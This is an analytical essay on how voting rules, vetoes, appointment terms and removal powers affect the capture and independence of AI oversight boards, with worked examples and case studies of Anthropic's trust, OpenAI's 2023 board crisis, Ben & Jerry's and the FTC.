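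Adding a fourth member raised the earnings of the members with two votes, even though the coalition that excluded the largest member formed in only 12% of games. The possibility of passing a proposal without the largest member was enough to weaken her position. A charter can do the same by giving the board a second, harder route to a decision, such as the unanimous override of Ana's veto.

### When a veto holder can also make proposals

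A veto becomes more dangerous when decisions stay in force until the board changes them, because each concession becomes the new default. Suppose three members share 100 units, split 34–33–33, and the member with 34 has a veto. A new split needs her vote and one other. She proposes 66–34–0, and the second member accepts because he gains one unit. Later she proposes 99–0–1, and the third member accepts because he also gains one unit.

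The example assumes that members think only about the current vote. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, shows that more patient members slow the veto holder's gains by demanding more in return for their support, but there is always an equilibrium in which the veto holder eventually gets nearly everything. In his laboratory experiments, the veto holder's share grew over time, and faster in less patient committees. But *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* shows that, in a similar model, the other members can protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares.

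Safety rules can erode in the same way. Suppose a developer's representative has a veto over changes to a board's testing rules. He can offer the cybersecurity expert stricter security tests in return for weaker biological ones, then offer the biologist a small improvement in the biological tests in return for weaker security tests. His veto stops the board from reversing either deal.

Nunnari finds that giving the veto holder fewer chances to propose only delays the outcome, but reserving all proposals for the other members prevents it. In a *Dissertation abstract* (2007) about the experiments with Kagel and Winter, Sung also recommends limiting veto holders' right to propose, for example by barring them from chairing committees. The recommendation has limits, since *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that veto power outweighed the power to propose when the researchers separated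 the two. Even so, a member who can veto an AI board's decisions should not chair the board or draft its motions.

In *Voting And Vetoing*, Winter (1994) examined two other possible remedies: setting a deadline for negotiations and adding members without a veto. A deadline helps an AI board only if the veto holder dislikes the default outcome. If the default is that a model stays on the market, a veto holder who represents the developer can wait for the deadline to pass.

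### Requiring some support from every group

A charter can protect several groups without giving any individual a veto. Suppose a board has three technical experts, three public representatives and three people with industry experience. A motion needs five of the nine votes, including at least one from each group.

The effect on the board's power to act follows in three steps:

1. Of the 512 possible coalitions, 256 have at least five members.
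2. A coalition of five or more can leave out one group only by drawing on the other six members. There are seven ways to do this for each group, or 21 in all.
3. That leaves 235 winning coalitions, so the power to act is 235/512, or 0.459, compared with 0.500 without the group rule.

| Rule for nine members | Power to act | Each member's Banzhaf measure | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
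| Five votes | 0.500 | 0.273 | Any five members |
| Five votes, at least one from each group | 0.459 | 0.262 | The three members of one group |
| A majority within each group | 0.125 | 0.125 | Two members of one group |

Requiring at least one vote from each group cuts the number of people needed to block a motion from five to three. The power to act and the Banzhaf measure barely change, because both are calculated as if members voted by coin flip, and three particular people rarely all refuse by chance. They may well all refuse if a single interest chose them. If the other members flip coins, a group of three that votes together blocks a motion 89% of the time under the plain five-vote rule and always under the group rule. When the three want a motion to pass, the group rule lowers their success rate from 89% to 77%.

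The mismatch grows with the size of the board. H.R.1, a US bill that never became law, would have created 15-member commissions to draw electoral districts, with five members from each of the two largest parties and five from neither. A majority would have needed at least one member from each group, according to a Cato Institute article. This rule would have left the power to act almost unchanged, at 0.495, but reduced the smallest blocking coalition from eight members to five.

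For an AI board, the group rule suits approvals better than halts, because an industry group could use it to block any halt. When the rule applies to approvals, a public group could use it to block any release. If the board needs five votes for both but applies the group rule only to approvals, three industry members can't keep a dangerous system running. Vacancies also matter, because if two of the three public representatives resign, the remaining one can veto every approval.

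The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies products from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with a third of the votes each. Equal shares alone don't protect a chamber. If a motion needed two thirds of the combined vote, two united chambers could pass it over the third's objections. If it needed a majority in every chamber, half the votes in one chamber, only a sixth of the total, could block it.

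Small differences in the wording of a voting rule can greatly change how easy it is to block a decision. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has a council with three chambers of four countries and one of 24, as Forethought describes. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the whole council and at least a tie in each chamber. Three countries in a small chamber can therefore block a decision, which would otherwise take 13 of the 36 members. If the rule required a majority in each chamber, two countries would be enough. If each country voted by coin flip, a motion would pass a chamber of four 69% of the time under the tie rule and 31% of the time under the majority rule.

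### Weighted votes in an international AI body

Some proposals would have governments build or oversee the most advanced AI together, and the countries that contribute most would probably want more votes. Forethought's survey, part of a series of papers on such a project, finds that weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join but leaves weaker ones more exposed to exploitation. The survey is an informal review that took about 20 hours, so it is more useful for its range of examples than as an authority on any one treaty.

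The survey's closest technical example is ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor. The European Union has about 45% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have about 9% each. If a body with these weights decided by simple majority, the EU would need only one partner to win, while the other six could win without the EU only if they all voted together. The EU would have a Banzhaf measure of 0.97 and each of the others 0.03. ITER avoids this on many important matters, including its budget, by requiring unanimity, which gives each of the seven members a veto regardless of its weight.

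A threshold between these extremes can create a veto without anyone writing one into the treaty, as it does for the United States at the International Monetary Fund. The table shows the same effect for a hypothetical AI body in which one leading country has 40% of the votes and six others have 10% each.

| Votes needed | Smallest blocking coalition | Leader's Shapley–Shubik index | Leader's Banzhaf measure | Power to act |
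|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | The leader and one other | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Two thirds | The leader alone | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Two thirds, or all countries but one | The leader and one other | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

Raising the threshold from a majority to two thirds gives the leader a veto, yet the leader's Shapley–Shubik index stays the same and its Banzhaf measure falls. A negotiator who looked only at the indices would miss the veto. The alternative route in the last row removes the veto and leaves the rest of the rule almost unchanged.

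Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications system, used both a cap on votes and a second way to pass decisions. From 1973 its rules limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Substantive decisions needed two thirds of the votes, so 40% would have been enough to block one. But the board of governors could also act if all but three of its members agreed, so the United States needed three allies to block a decision.

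Intelsat's earlier rules dealt with deadlock by lowering the voting threshold over time. When members were not unanimous, key decisions needed the US votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. This prevented endless obstruction, but it also let the United States get its way by waiting. An AI body could use a falling threshold for budgets and appointments, but using one to approve dangerous systems would reward a country for refusing to compromise until the threshold fell.

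In the Council of the European Union, a proposal from the European Commission passes if 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, support it. It also passes if fewer than four states object, so the three largest can't block it alone. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018) found in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* that this second rule changed the result for only ten of the roughly 268 million possible coalitions among 28 states. The rule is meant to rule out a few particular vetoes, so it barely affects a measure averaged over all coalitions.

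Combining two counts can also shift power unexpectedly when membership changes. When Britain left the EU, every remaining state's share rose in both counts, yet Kirsch and colleagues calculated that the smallest states would lose power. Malta's Banzhaf index fell by more than 4%, while Poland's rose by more than 28%. One reason is that the number of states needed dropped from 16 to 15, which made that requirement easier to meet. An international AI body that starts with a few allies and hopes to add more should recalculate everyone's power, and list the smallest blocking coalitions again, before each country joins or leaves.

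## Appointments, terms and removal

An outsider who can't win over a board's members can wait for them to leave and influence who replaces them. Capturing a board this way takes a series of appointments, and the members' terms largely determine how long that takes. Figures without a named source are new calculations. They assume that whoever appoints a member controls that member's vote, which overstates the danger because appointees often don't vote as the people who chose them wanted.

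### Years to control

If an outsider chooses every replacement on a board of seven with seven-year terms, one of which ends each year, and approving a release takes five votes, the outsider can block approvals after three years, win any simple-majority vote after four and approve a release after five. On a board of n members where one seat opens each year, the number of years the outsider needs to pass a motion and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1.

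Early departures shorten these waits. The table assumes that each member the outsider didn't choose also has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year.

| Years elapsed | Chance of at least three seats | Chance of at least four | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two | 65% | 24% | 5% |
| Three | 100% | 72% | 30% |
| Four | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

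The outsider will probably be able to block approvals after two years and have a majority after three. An outsider who can cause one extra departure a year, for example by offering a member a better job, would have a majority after two years and five votes after three.

Dividing the power to appoint protects a board better than staggering terms does. If the outsider fills three particular seats and an independent body fills the other four, the outsider never gets a majority. If each vacancy instead has an even chance of going to the outsider's candidate, the outsider's chance of a majority is 6% after four years and 50% after seven, when every seat has been refilled once.

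Staggered terms also slow the recovery of a captured board. If an outsider has captured all seven seats, an honest appointer needs three years to fill enough seats to block releases under the five-vote rule, and four years to regain a majority.

Many companies stagger terms by dividing their directors into three classes and electing one class a year. A board of seven would have classes of two, two and three. An outsider who wins every seat in two successive elections holds four seats, or five if one election was for the class of three. Although each director serves for three years, an outsider can therefore gain a majority in the 12 months between one annual meeting and the next.

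A power to remove members can cancel the protection that long terms provide. Suppose a simple majority can remove a colleague for any reason and the outsider fills the vacancies. Once the outsider has four seats, those members can remove the other three and the outsider can replace them, so the outsider can get a release approved after four years instead of five. Removing a member should therefore take at least as many votes as approving a release.

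### Boards that choose their own members

A board that fills its own vacancies doesn't depend on an outside appointer, but its members have to consider how each new member will vote on later appointments.

Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (2001) studied this problem in *Voting for Voters*. In their model, a society holds several rounds of admissions, one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, and members care about whom they share the society with. A member may put off voting for a friend, because a friend who joins early can bring in other people. A member may even benefit from voting for an enemy, because the enemy's arrival changes whom the others admit.

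Kevin Roberts's *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999) examines clubs whose current members decide the club's size by majority vote. Each admission can change who forms the majority. A majority may keep the club at a size it doesn't like, because moving to a size it prefers would give the next decision to people who want to go further.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) extended this reasoning to constitutions and coalitions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. They found that people often resist changes that would make them better off because they fear the changes that would follow. An arrangement can last because the alternatives that enough people prefer to it are themselves unstable.

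For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe sit on a small board and decide by majority whether to add members. Two candidates, Dev and Ewa, have technical skills the board needs but are more lenient about releases than they are. Two other candidates are even more lenient. The table shows, on an invented scale, how satisfied each person would be in a year with a board of each size.

| Member | Three seats | Five seats | Seven seats |
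|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | Not a member | 4 | 5 |
| Ewa | Not a member | 3 | 5 |

Ben and Chloe both prefer five seats to three, so they would admit Dev and Ewa if the board could not expand again. But Chloe, Dev and Ewa prefer seven seats to five, and they would have three of the five votes. If they expand the board again a year later, Ben gets 5 points in the first year and 2 in each later year. He gets 3 every year if he refuses the first expansion. If he looks more than three years ahead, he votes no, and the board goes without the skills that he and Chloe both want.

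A stricter rule for the second step would solve this. If going from five seats to seven required four votes, Ana and Ben could block it together, so Ben could safely vote for Dev and Ewa. Making later changes harder can therefore make a good first change possible.

The same problem arises when members vote on the voting rule itself. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson call a rule *self-stable* if no alternative could win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it. Suppose four members of a seven-member board want approvals and rule changes to require four votes, and the other three want them to require five. A five-vote rule would survive because the four members who want to replace it are one vote short, and a four-vote rule would survive because only three members oppose it. Whichever of the two rules the founders wrote therefore stays in place.

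This stability can depend on a single seat. If one of the three supporters of the five-vote rule leaves and the successor prefers four votes, five members can lower the threshold. An outsider who wants that change and already has four members in favor needs only one appointment, or two if amendments took six votes. Barberà and Jackson also study constitutions of this kind, with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules.

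### What three of Anthropic's trustees could do in a year

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Three lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that short terms ensure frequent re-evaluation by peers. Anthropic chose the first trustees and has a right to be consulted about later appointments, but it cannot vote on them.

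Suppose all five positions are filled and the trustees decide by majority. Three trustees who agree can refuse to renew the other two as their terms end and then choose the replacements, so within a year the three could have chosen every other trustee. The two can't prevent this even if they may vote on their own renewals, because they have only two of the five votes.

The three already controlled the trust's choice of directors, so replacing their colleagues would gain them no seats on the company's board. But they could then lose the support of any two trustees and still have a majority. Replacing their colleagues would also remove the people best placed to notice and object to what the three were doing. If trustees served five-year terms, with one ending each year, replacing them would take between two and five years.

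Under some procedures, even two trustees could take over. Suppose that trustees can't vote on their own renewal, that a tied vote ends a trustee's term, and that a majority of those in office fills vacancies. An outsider has two allies among the five, and the terms of two independent trustees end first:

1. Four trustees vote on the first renewal. They split 2–2, so the first independent trustee leaves.
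2. Three trustees vote on the second renewal. The allies win 2–1, so the second independent trustee leaves.
3. The two allies outvote the last independent trustee and fill both vacancies, which gives the outsider four of the five positions.

If an ally's term ended first, the three independent trustees could remove that ally by three votes to one, so control would depend on the order in which terms end. Letting trustees stay until a majority of all five positions elects a successor would prevent this, but trustees could then remain past their terms during a deadlock.

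It isn't clear whether the trust's procedures allow this. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The important clauses are those on ties, votes on one's own renewal, and terms that end without a successor.

Short terms also help an honest majority, which can drop a captured colleague within a year. They strengthen whoever has the majority, so they suit a body whose majority is trustworthy and hard to change. But the trust's membership is changing quickly. Of the four trustees Lichtenberg lists, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026 and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. The other two are the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national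 security think tank.

### Anthropic's planned three-class board

Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once the founders' special voting share lapses. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this structure to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually so that shareholders can hold them to account.

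If the trust keeps its share of the board seats, it will still elect four of the seven directors, and ordinary Class A shareholders will elect the other three. If one of those three seats is in each class of directors, an investor who wins every election will need three elections to take them all and will still not have a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although he sees it more as a good-governance body than a safety body.

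The classes may do little to slow a takeover of the board's four trust-elected seats by someone who has captured the trust. The trust can remove the directors it elects, and if it can do this without cause, it can replace all four at once. Delaware law normally requires cause to remove directors from a board with staggered classes, but a company's certificate can provide otherwise. If the trust needed cause and its four seats were spread over all three classes, replacing all four directors would take three elections. An honest trust would have to wait just as long to replace four captured directors.

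If the trust lost its special share as well, the ordinary shareholders could elect all seven directors, and an outsider could gain a majority in two elections. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the share's disappearance and for its transfer to someone who isn't bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. That would make it hard to prove that captured directors had broken the provisions.

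### Who can end the trust

Investors also have a way to override the trust. As the lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described it in 2023, three groups could make changes that materially alter the trust or its rights:

- the trustees and the stockholders together
- the trustees and the directors together, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board
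- a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees

The second route closed in February 2026, when the trust gained its majority. The third, which the lawyers call a "failsafe" for stockholders, requires a supermajority that rises over time.

Reports put that supermajority at 85% of the votes, but the opening summary of Anthropic's Form S-1 gives no percentage and says only that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the company's directors. loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation in force in early October. That certificate let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any override is therefore probably in the unpublished trust agreement.

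If the figure is 85%, the people who can block an override depend on which votes count.

| Votes that count toward the 85% | Who could block an override |
|---|---|
| All votes on general matters | The founders' company alone, or holders of about 30% of Class A shares |
| Class A votes only | Holders of more than 15% of Class A shares |
| All shares with a financial stake | Amazon and Google together |

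Under the first rule, investors couldn't end the trust without the founders, whose company has 50.1% of the votes. The founders would need support from holders of about 70% of the Class A votes.

Under the second rule, the founders would nearly have a veto through their own shares. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of the company. If Amazon, Google and the fund hold nearly all the Class N shares, the founders' shares make up about 15% of Class A. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the seven with about 3% of Class A.

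Under the third rule, Amazon's 14.6% of the stock would fall just short of a veto, but Amazon and Google together would have 28%, which is enough for one. Under any of these rules, an override would be much harder to pass if the threshold were based on all outstanding votes rather than only votes cast. It would then fail whenever fewer than 85% of the eligible votes were cast, even if all of them supported it.

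### Whether the override restrains the trust or makes it powerless

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, defend the override from the investors' side. They call bodies like Anthropic's trust "self-appointed mission guardians" because these bodies choose their own members and can overrule investors to serve a mission. A company can't easily reward guardians for success, because benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to measure, and investors can't replace them. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much, harming both investors and the mission, as well as too little, which is what critics usually worry about.

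Fried and Reiter's evidence is that the only two companies whose guardians investors couldn't dismiss, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both had public crises in which the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis, perhaps because its investors have what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". But with only three companies to compare, Anthropic's record could equally be due to its choice of trustees, the lack so far of a serious conflict with investors, or its youth, since Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about two decades before its crisis.

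Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trustees less able to pursue their mission and more likely to do too little. They also expect few companies to adopt guardians whom investors can't remove, so they advise regulators not to rely on companies to restrain themselves in this way. Even if one company's guardians gave up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, a competitor without guardians could take it.

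AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued against the override before the trust had its board majority. It said the public information was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders might never need to use the override, because the threat of it could be enough to deter the trust. AI Lab Watch also suspected that a few investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, held enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach. It took the company's silence about the percentages as a sign that they were unfavourable.

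The threat of an override limits how much the trust's decisions can cost investors. Suppose an override would cost them $10 billion in legal work, lost staff and damage to the company's reputation. They would tolerate a decision by the trust that cost them $5 billion, but not one that cost $50 billion. Trustees who expect this will avoid the $50 billion decision, and an observer would see no conflict. This is a serious limit for a safety body, because delaying a dangerous model could cost investors far more than an ordinary disagreement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test of the company's commitment comes when the public benefit is costly.

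Both sides agree that the override weakens the trust, but how much depends on the threshold and on who could block it. If 85% of all general votes must agree, AI Lab Watch's concern about Amazon and Google is weaker since the public offering, because their Class N shares carry no general votes. The trustees would then most need the founders' support, which makes the trust safer from investors but is a weakness if the trust is supposed to check the founders. If the founders' special share doesn't count, investors pose a greater threat, which will grow as the founders give away their stock.

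Publishing the trust agreement would show which case applies. The designer of a new trust could also require an override to pass two votes held six months apart. The delay would give the public time to hear the trustees' side and would stop investors from ending the trust during a dispute over a single release.

### The same people on two boards

A second board protects against capture only if an outsider has to win over different people to control it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every OpenAI Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the corporation that the Foundation controls. OpenAI accepted conditions requiring it to have at least two Foundation directors who weren't on the corporation's board within a year.

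Whether OpenAI met the October 2026 deadline is unconfirmed, but meeting it would barely change how many people an outsider must win over to control both the Foundation's board and the corporation's. The table shows that number, assuming the corporation has seven directors and both boards decide by majority. In every row but the last, all seven directors also sit on the Foundation's board.

| Foundation directors who aren't on the corporation's board | Size of the Foundation's board | People needed to control both boards |
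|---|---|---|
| One | Eight | Five |
| Two | Nine | Five |
| Four | Eleven | Six |
| Six | Thirteen | Seven |
| Eight, with no overlap | Eight | Nine |

Adding a second separate director doesn't raise the number, and could make the Foundation less likely to stop a decision by the corporation. If all the directors vote by coin flip, and those who sit on both boards vote the same way twice, a Foundation with one separate director rejects 27% of the motions that the corporation's board passes. The Foundation needs five votes to approve a motion, so one that passed the corporation's board 4–3 fails if the separate director votes no. With two separate directors, both must vote no to block such a motion, and the Foundation rejects only 14%.

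The separate directors have no duties to the corporation, and they can still raise objections that the others would rather not hear. But they can't outvote the seven shared directors if those seven agree. Requiring most of the Foundation's directors to stay off the corporation's board would do much more to make the Foundation an independent check.

Even fully separating the two boards doesn't prevent capture if the outsider first gains control of five of the Foundation's eight directors, because those five can appoint the corporation's board. Anthropic's two-tier structure has the same weakness, although none of its four trustees was a director in October.

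### Commissions whose members a president can dismiss

Public commissions in the United States used to rely on long, staggered terms to delay a new president's control of them. Members of the Federal Trade Commission serve for seven years, and the commission typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. So a new president from the other party needs to replace only one of the three opposing members to gain a majority.

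Suppose the five terms end in five different years of a seven-year cycle, in random order, and nobody leaves early. The first of the three opponents' terms ends after two years on average. There is a 43% chance that it ends in the first year, and a 3% chance that none of the three ends during a four-year presidency. Resignations would speed this up, while slow Senate confirmations would delay it. Devins and Lewis (2008) argued in *Not-So Independent Agencies* that gaining this majority became more important as the parties polarised, because commissioners increasingly shared the views of the party that chose them.

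In March 2025, President Trump removed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the president may now dismiss the commissioners, and the heads of many other independent agencies, at will.

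According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling expressly overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction. But the ruling doesn't apply to every agency. In another decision the same day, the Court didn't let the president remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports.

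If a president has the power to dismiss members of a five-member commission with two allies and three opponents, the president can dismiss two opponents and have a 2–1 majority the same day, without the Senate's consent, as long as the remaining three are a quorum. A cap on each party's seats doesn't prevent this, because it limits whom the president can appoint but lets the president leave the other party's seats empty. Justice Elena Kagan warned, in a dissent at an earlier stage of the case, that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

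Congress could still make dismissals less useful by basing the voting threshold on all seats, including vacant ones. On a five-seat federal AI commission, the president's two allies couldn't reach three votes until the Senate confirmed a third member. But each dismissal would have the same effect as a no vote, so a president who wanted a model released could still prevent the commission from halting it.

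*Trump v. Slaughter* rests on the president's powers under Article II of the US Constitution, so it doesn't apply to state commissions or to private boards such as Anthropic's trust. A charter or state law can still protect their members from dismissal without cause. It should also specify who decides whether there is cause, because the protection is weak if the developer, or a majority it appointed, makes that decision.

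## Influence that vote counts miss

A board can pass a decision and still lose the dispute over it, because it depends on others to carry out its decisions, bring matters to it and keep it informed. This happened to OpenAI's board in 2023 and to the board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and 2022. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

### How OpenAI's board came to have four votes

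OpenAI's nonprofit board shrank from nine directors to six in the first seven months of 2023. The six were evenly split between executives and outsiders, according to AIPressRoom, which republished a Wired article. The executives were chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the nonprofit's bylaws from January 2016. They let a majority of the directors remove a colleague by signing a written consent, without cause, notice or a meeting. They also cap the board at seven, so OpenAI must have amended them before it had nine directors. The table uses the 2016 removal rule, on the assumption that it stayed the same.

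| 2023 | Directors in office | Votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | Nine | Five |
| January, after Reid Hoffman left | Eight | Five |
| March, after Shivon Zilis left | Seven | Four |
| July, after Will Hurd left | Six | Four |

In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures brought about. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*.

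From March onward, Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes to remove Altman. Hurd's departure in July didn't lower the number of votes needed, but it left one fewer person who might object or warn Altman.

All six directors had the same Banzhaf measure. But if Altman and Brockman were certain to vote no, all four of the others had to agree, so each of them was pivotal. Without Sutskever, the three outsiders could only have tied the vote, and Altman would have stayed. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner, after she published an article that he thought praised a competitor. Her departure would have given the three executives a majority on a five-member board.

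On 16 November, the four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026). Under the 2016 bylaws, removing a director took a majority of signatures, but any other board decision made in writing had to be unanimous. The four therefore had to remove Altman and Brockman from the board first, so that they were the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive unanimously. If they had dismissed Altman as chief executive first, they would have needed his own signature or a meeting with 48 hours' notice.

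### How the board lost with a majority intact

The board announced the dismissal on 17 November. Over the next five days, people with no vote on the board reversed it. Fried and Reiter report that investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return, and that Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, announced that he and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team. On 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

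Sutskever and Murati both signed the employees' letter. Even without Sutskever, the three outsiders had three of the board's four remaining votes, so nobody could have outvoted them. They agreed to bring Altman back because the company was about to lose roughly 90% of its staff, and all of them except D'Angelo gave up their seats.

A voting game can represent staff influence by adding the staff as another player. If a dismissal works only when the board votes for it and most employees stay, the employees have a veto. Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Some witnesses at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI blamed bad legal advice instead, while outside experts told Atkins (2026) that poor governance was the more likely cause.

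Verfassungsblog (2026) instead says that pressure from Microsoft forced the directors to resign. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return, but said that Microsoft had prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Microsoft's influence is hard to separate from that of the employees, whose threat to leave was credible partly because Microsoft had offered to hire them. At one point, OpenAI's executives said they would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. A board that plans to dismiss a chief executive should therefore work out beforehand who might leave, who would hire them and what it can tell them.

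Since October 2025, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The for-profit board then had seven directors, including Altman. Two thirds of the other six is four, which is also a simple majority of six. With seven nonemployee directors, the new rule would require five votes, while a simple majority would be four.

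### How Unilever got round Ben & Jerry's board

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board with limited powers. Nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. Unilever filled the other two seats, so it could win a majority vote only if at least four of the nine joined its two directors.

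The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff reported. The board sometimes prevailed even on operations. By its own account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 after the board objected.

In July 2021, the board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, because he also sold ice cream in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Fried and Reiter describe how Unilever worked around the decision:

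1. The chief executive had a sentence added to the public announcement, against the board's wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".
2. In June 2022, before the licence expired, Unilever gave Zinger the rights he needed to run the business there permanently, including the Hebrew version of the brand.
3. In late 2025, Unilever's ice cream business became a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct.

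Only the two company appointees remained. The owner had removed a nine-vote majority without winning over any of its members. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

The board had a right to stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that damaged its integrity, but it sued over the transfer to Zinger only after the deal had closed. A veto is of little use if its holder learns of a transaction too late to use it, so a charter should combine each veto with a notice period and bar the company from completing the transaction before that period ends. The charter should also bar the owner from changing the qualifications required of sitting members.

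### Whether the boards hurt their own missions

Fried and Reiter claim that both boards achieved the opposite of what they wanted, based on how the two disputes ended. Zinger, whose licence had been about to expire, gained permanent rights. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, most of the directors who had removed him left, and researchers known for their concern about safety later founded competing companies. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he wasn't saying the directors had done the wrong thing, only that their attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it.

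The claim is strongest for the Israeli licence, where the result was the opposite of the board's specific aim. Even there, the board gained something from the dispute. In a settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. The board has since accused Unilever of breaking these promises.

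The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. Nobody knows how safe its models would have been if the board had left Altman in place, or whether Sutskever and Murati would have stayed. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", and they accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety.

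Two cases are also too few to show how often such boards fail. If only half of such boards ended this way, two picked at random would still both fail a quarter of the time. The two boards had worked for a combined 25 years or so before their crises, which suggests that a crisis in any one year is unlikely. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that if a board makes a decision it can't enforce, the other side may respond by weakening the board.

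### How the order of votes can decide the result

Whoever sets a board's agenda can sometimes choose the result without casting a vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe decide by majority whether to release a model fully, release it only to selected customers, or withhold it.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Full release | Limited release | Withhold |
| Ben | Limited release | Withhold | Full release |
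| Chloe | Withhold | Full release | Limited release |

Chloe puts a limited release last because she thinks it would expose the public to much of the risk while keeping outside researchers from testing the model. A majority prefers a full release to a limited one, a limited release to withholding, and withholding to a full release, so every option loses to one of the others. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on the order of the votes.

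| First vote | Final vote is against | Result if members vote for what they prefer each time | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release or withhold | Full release | Full release | Withhold |
| Full release or limited release | Withhold | Withhold | Limited release |
| Withhold or full release | Limited release | Limited release | Full release |

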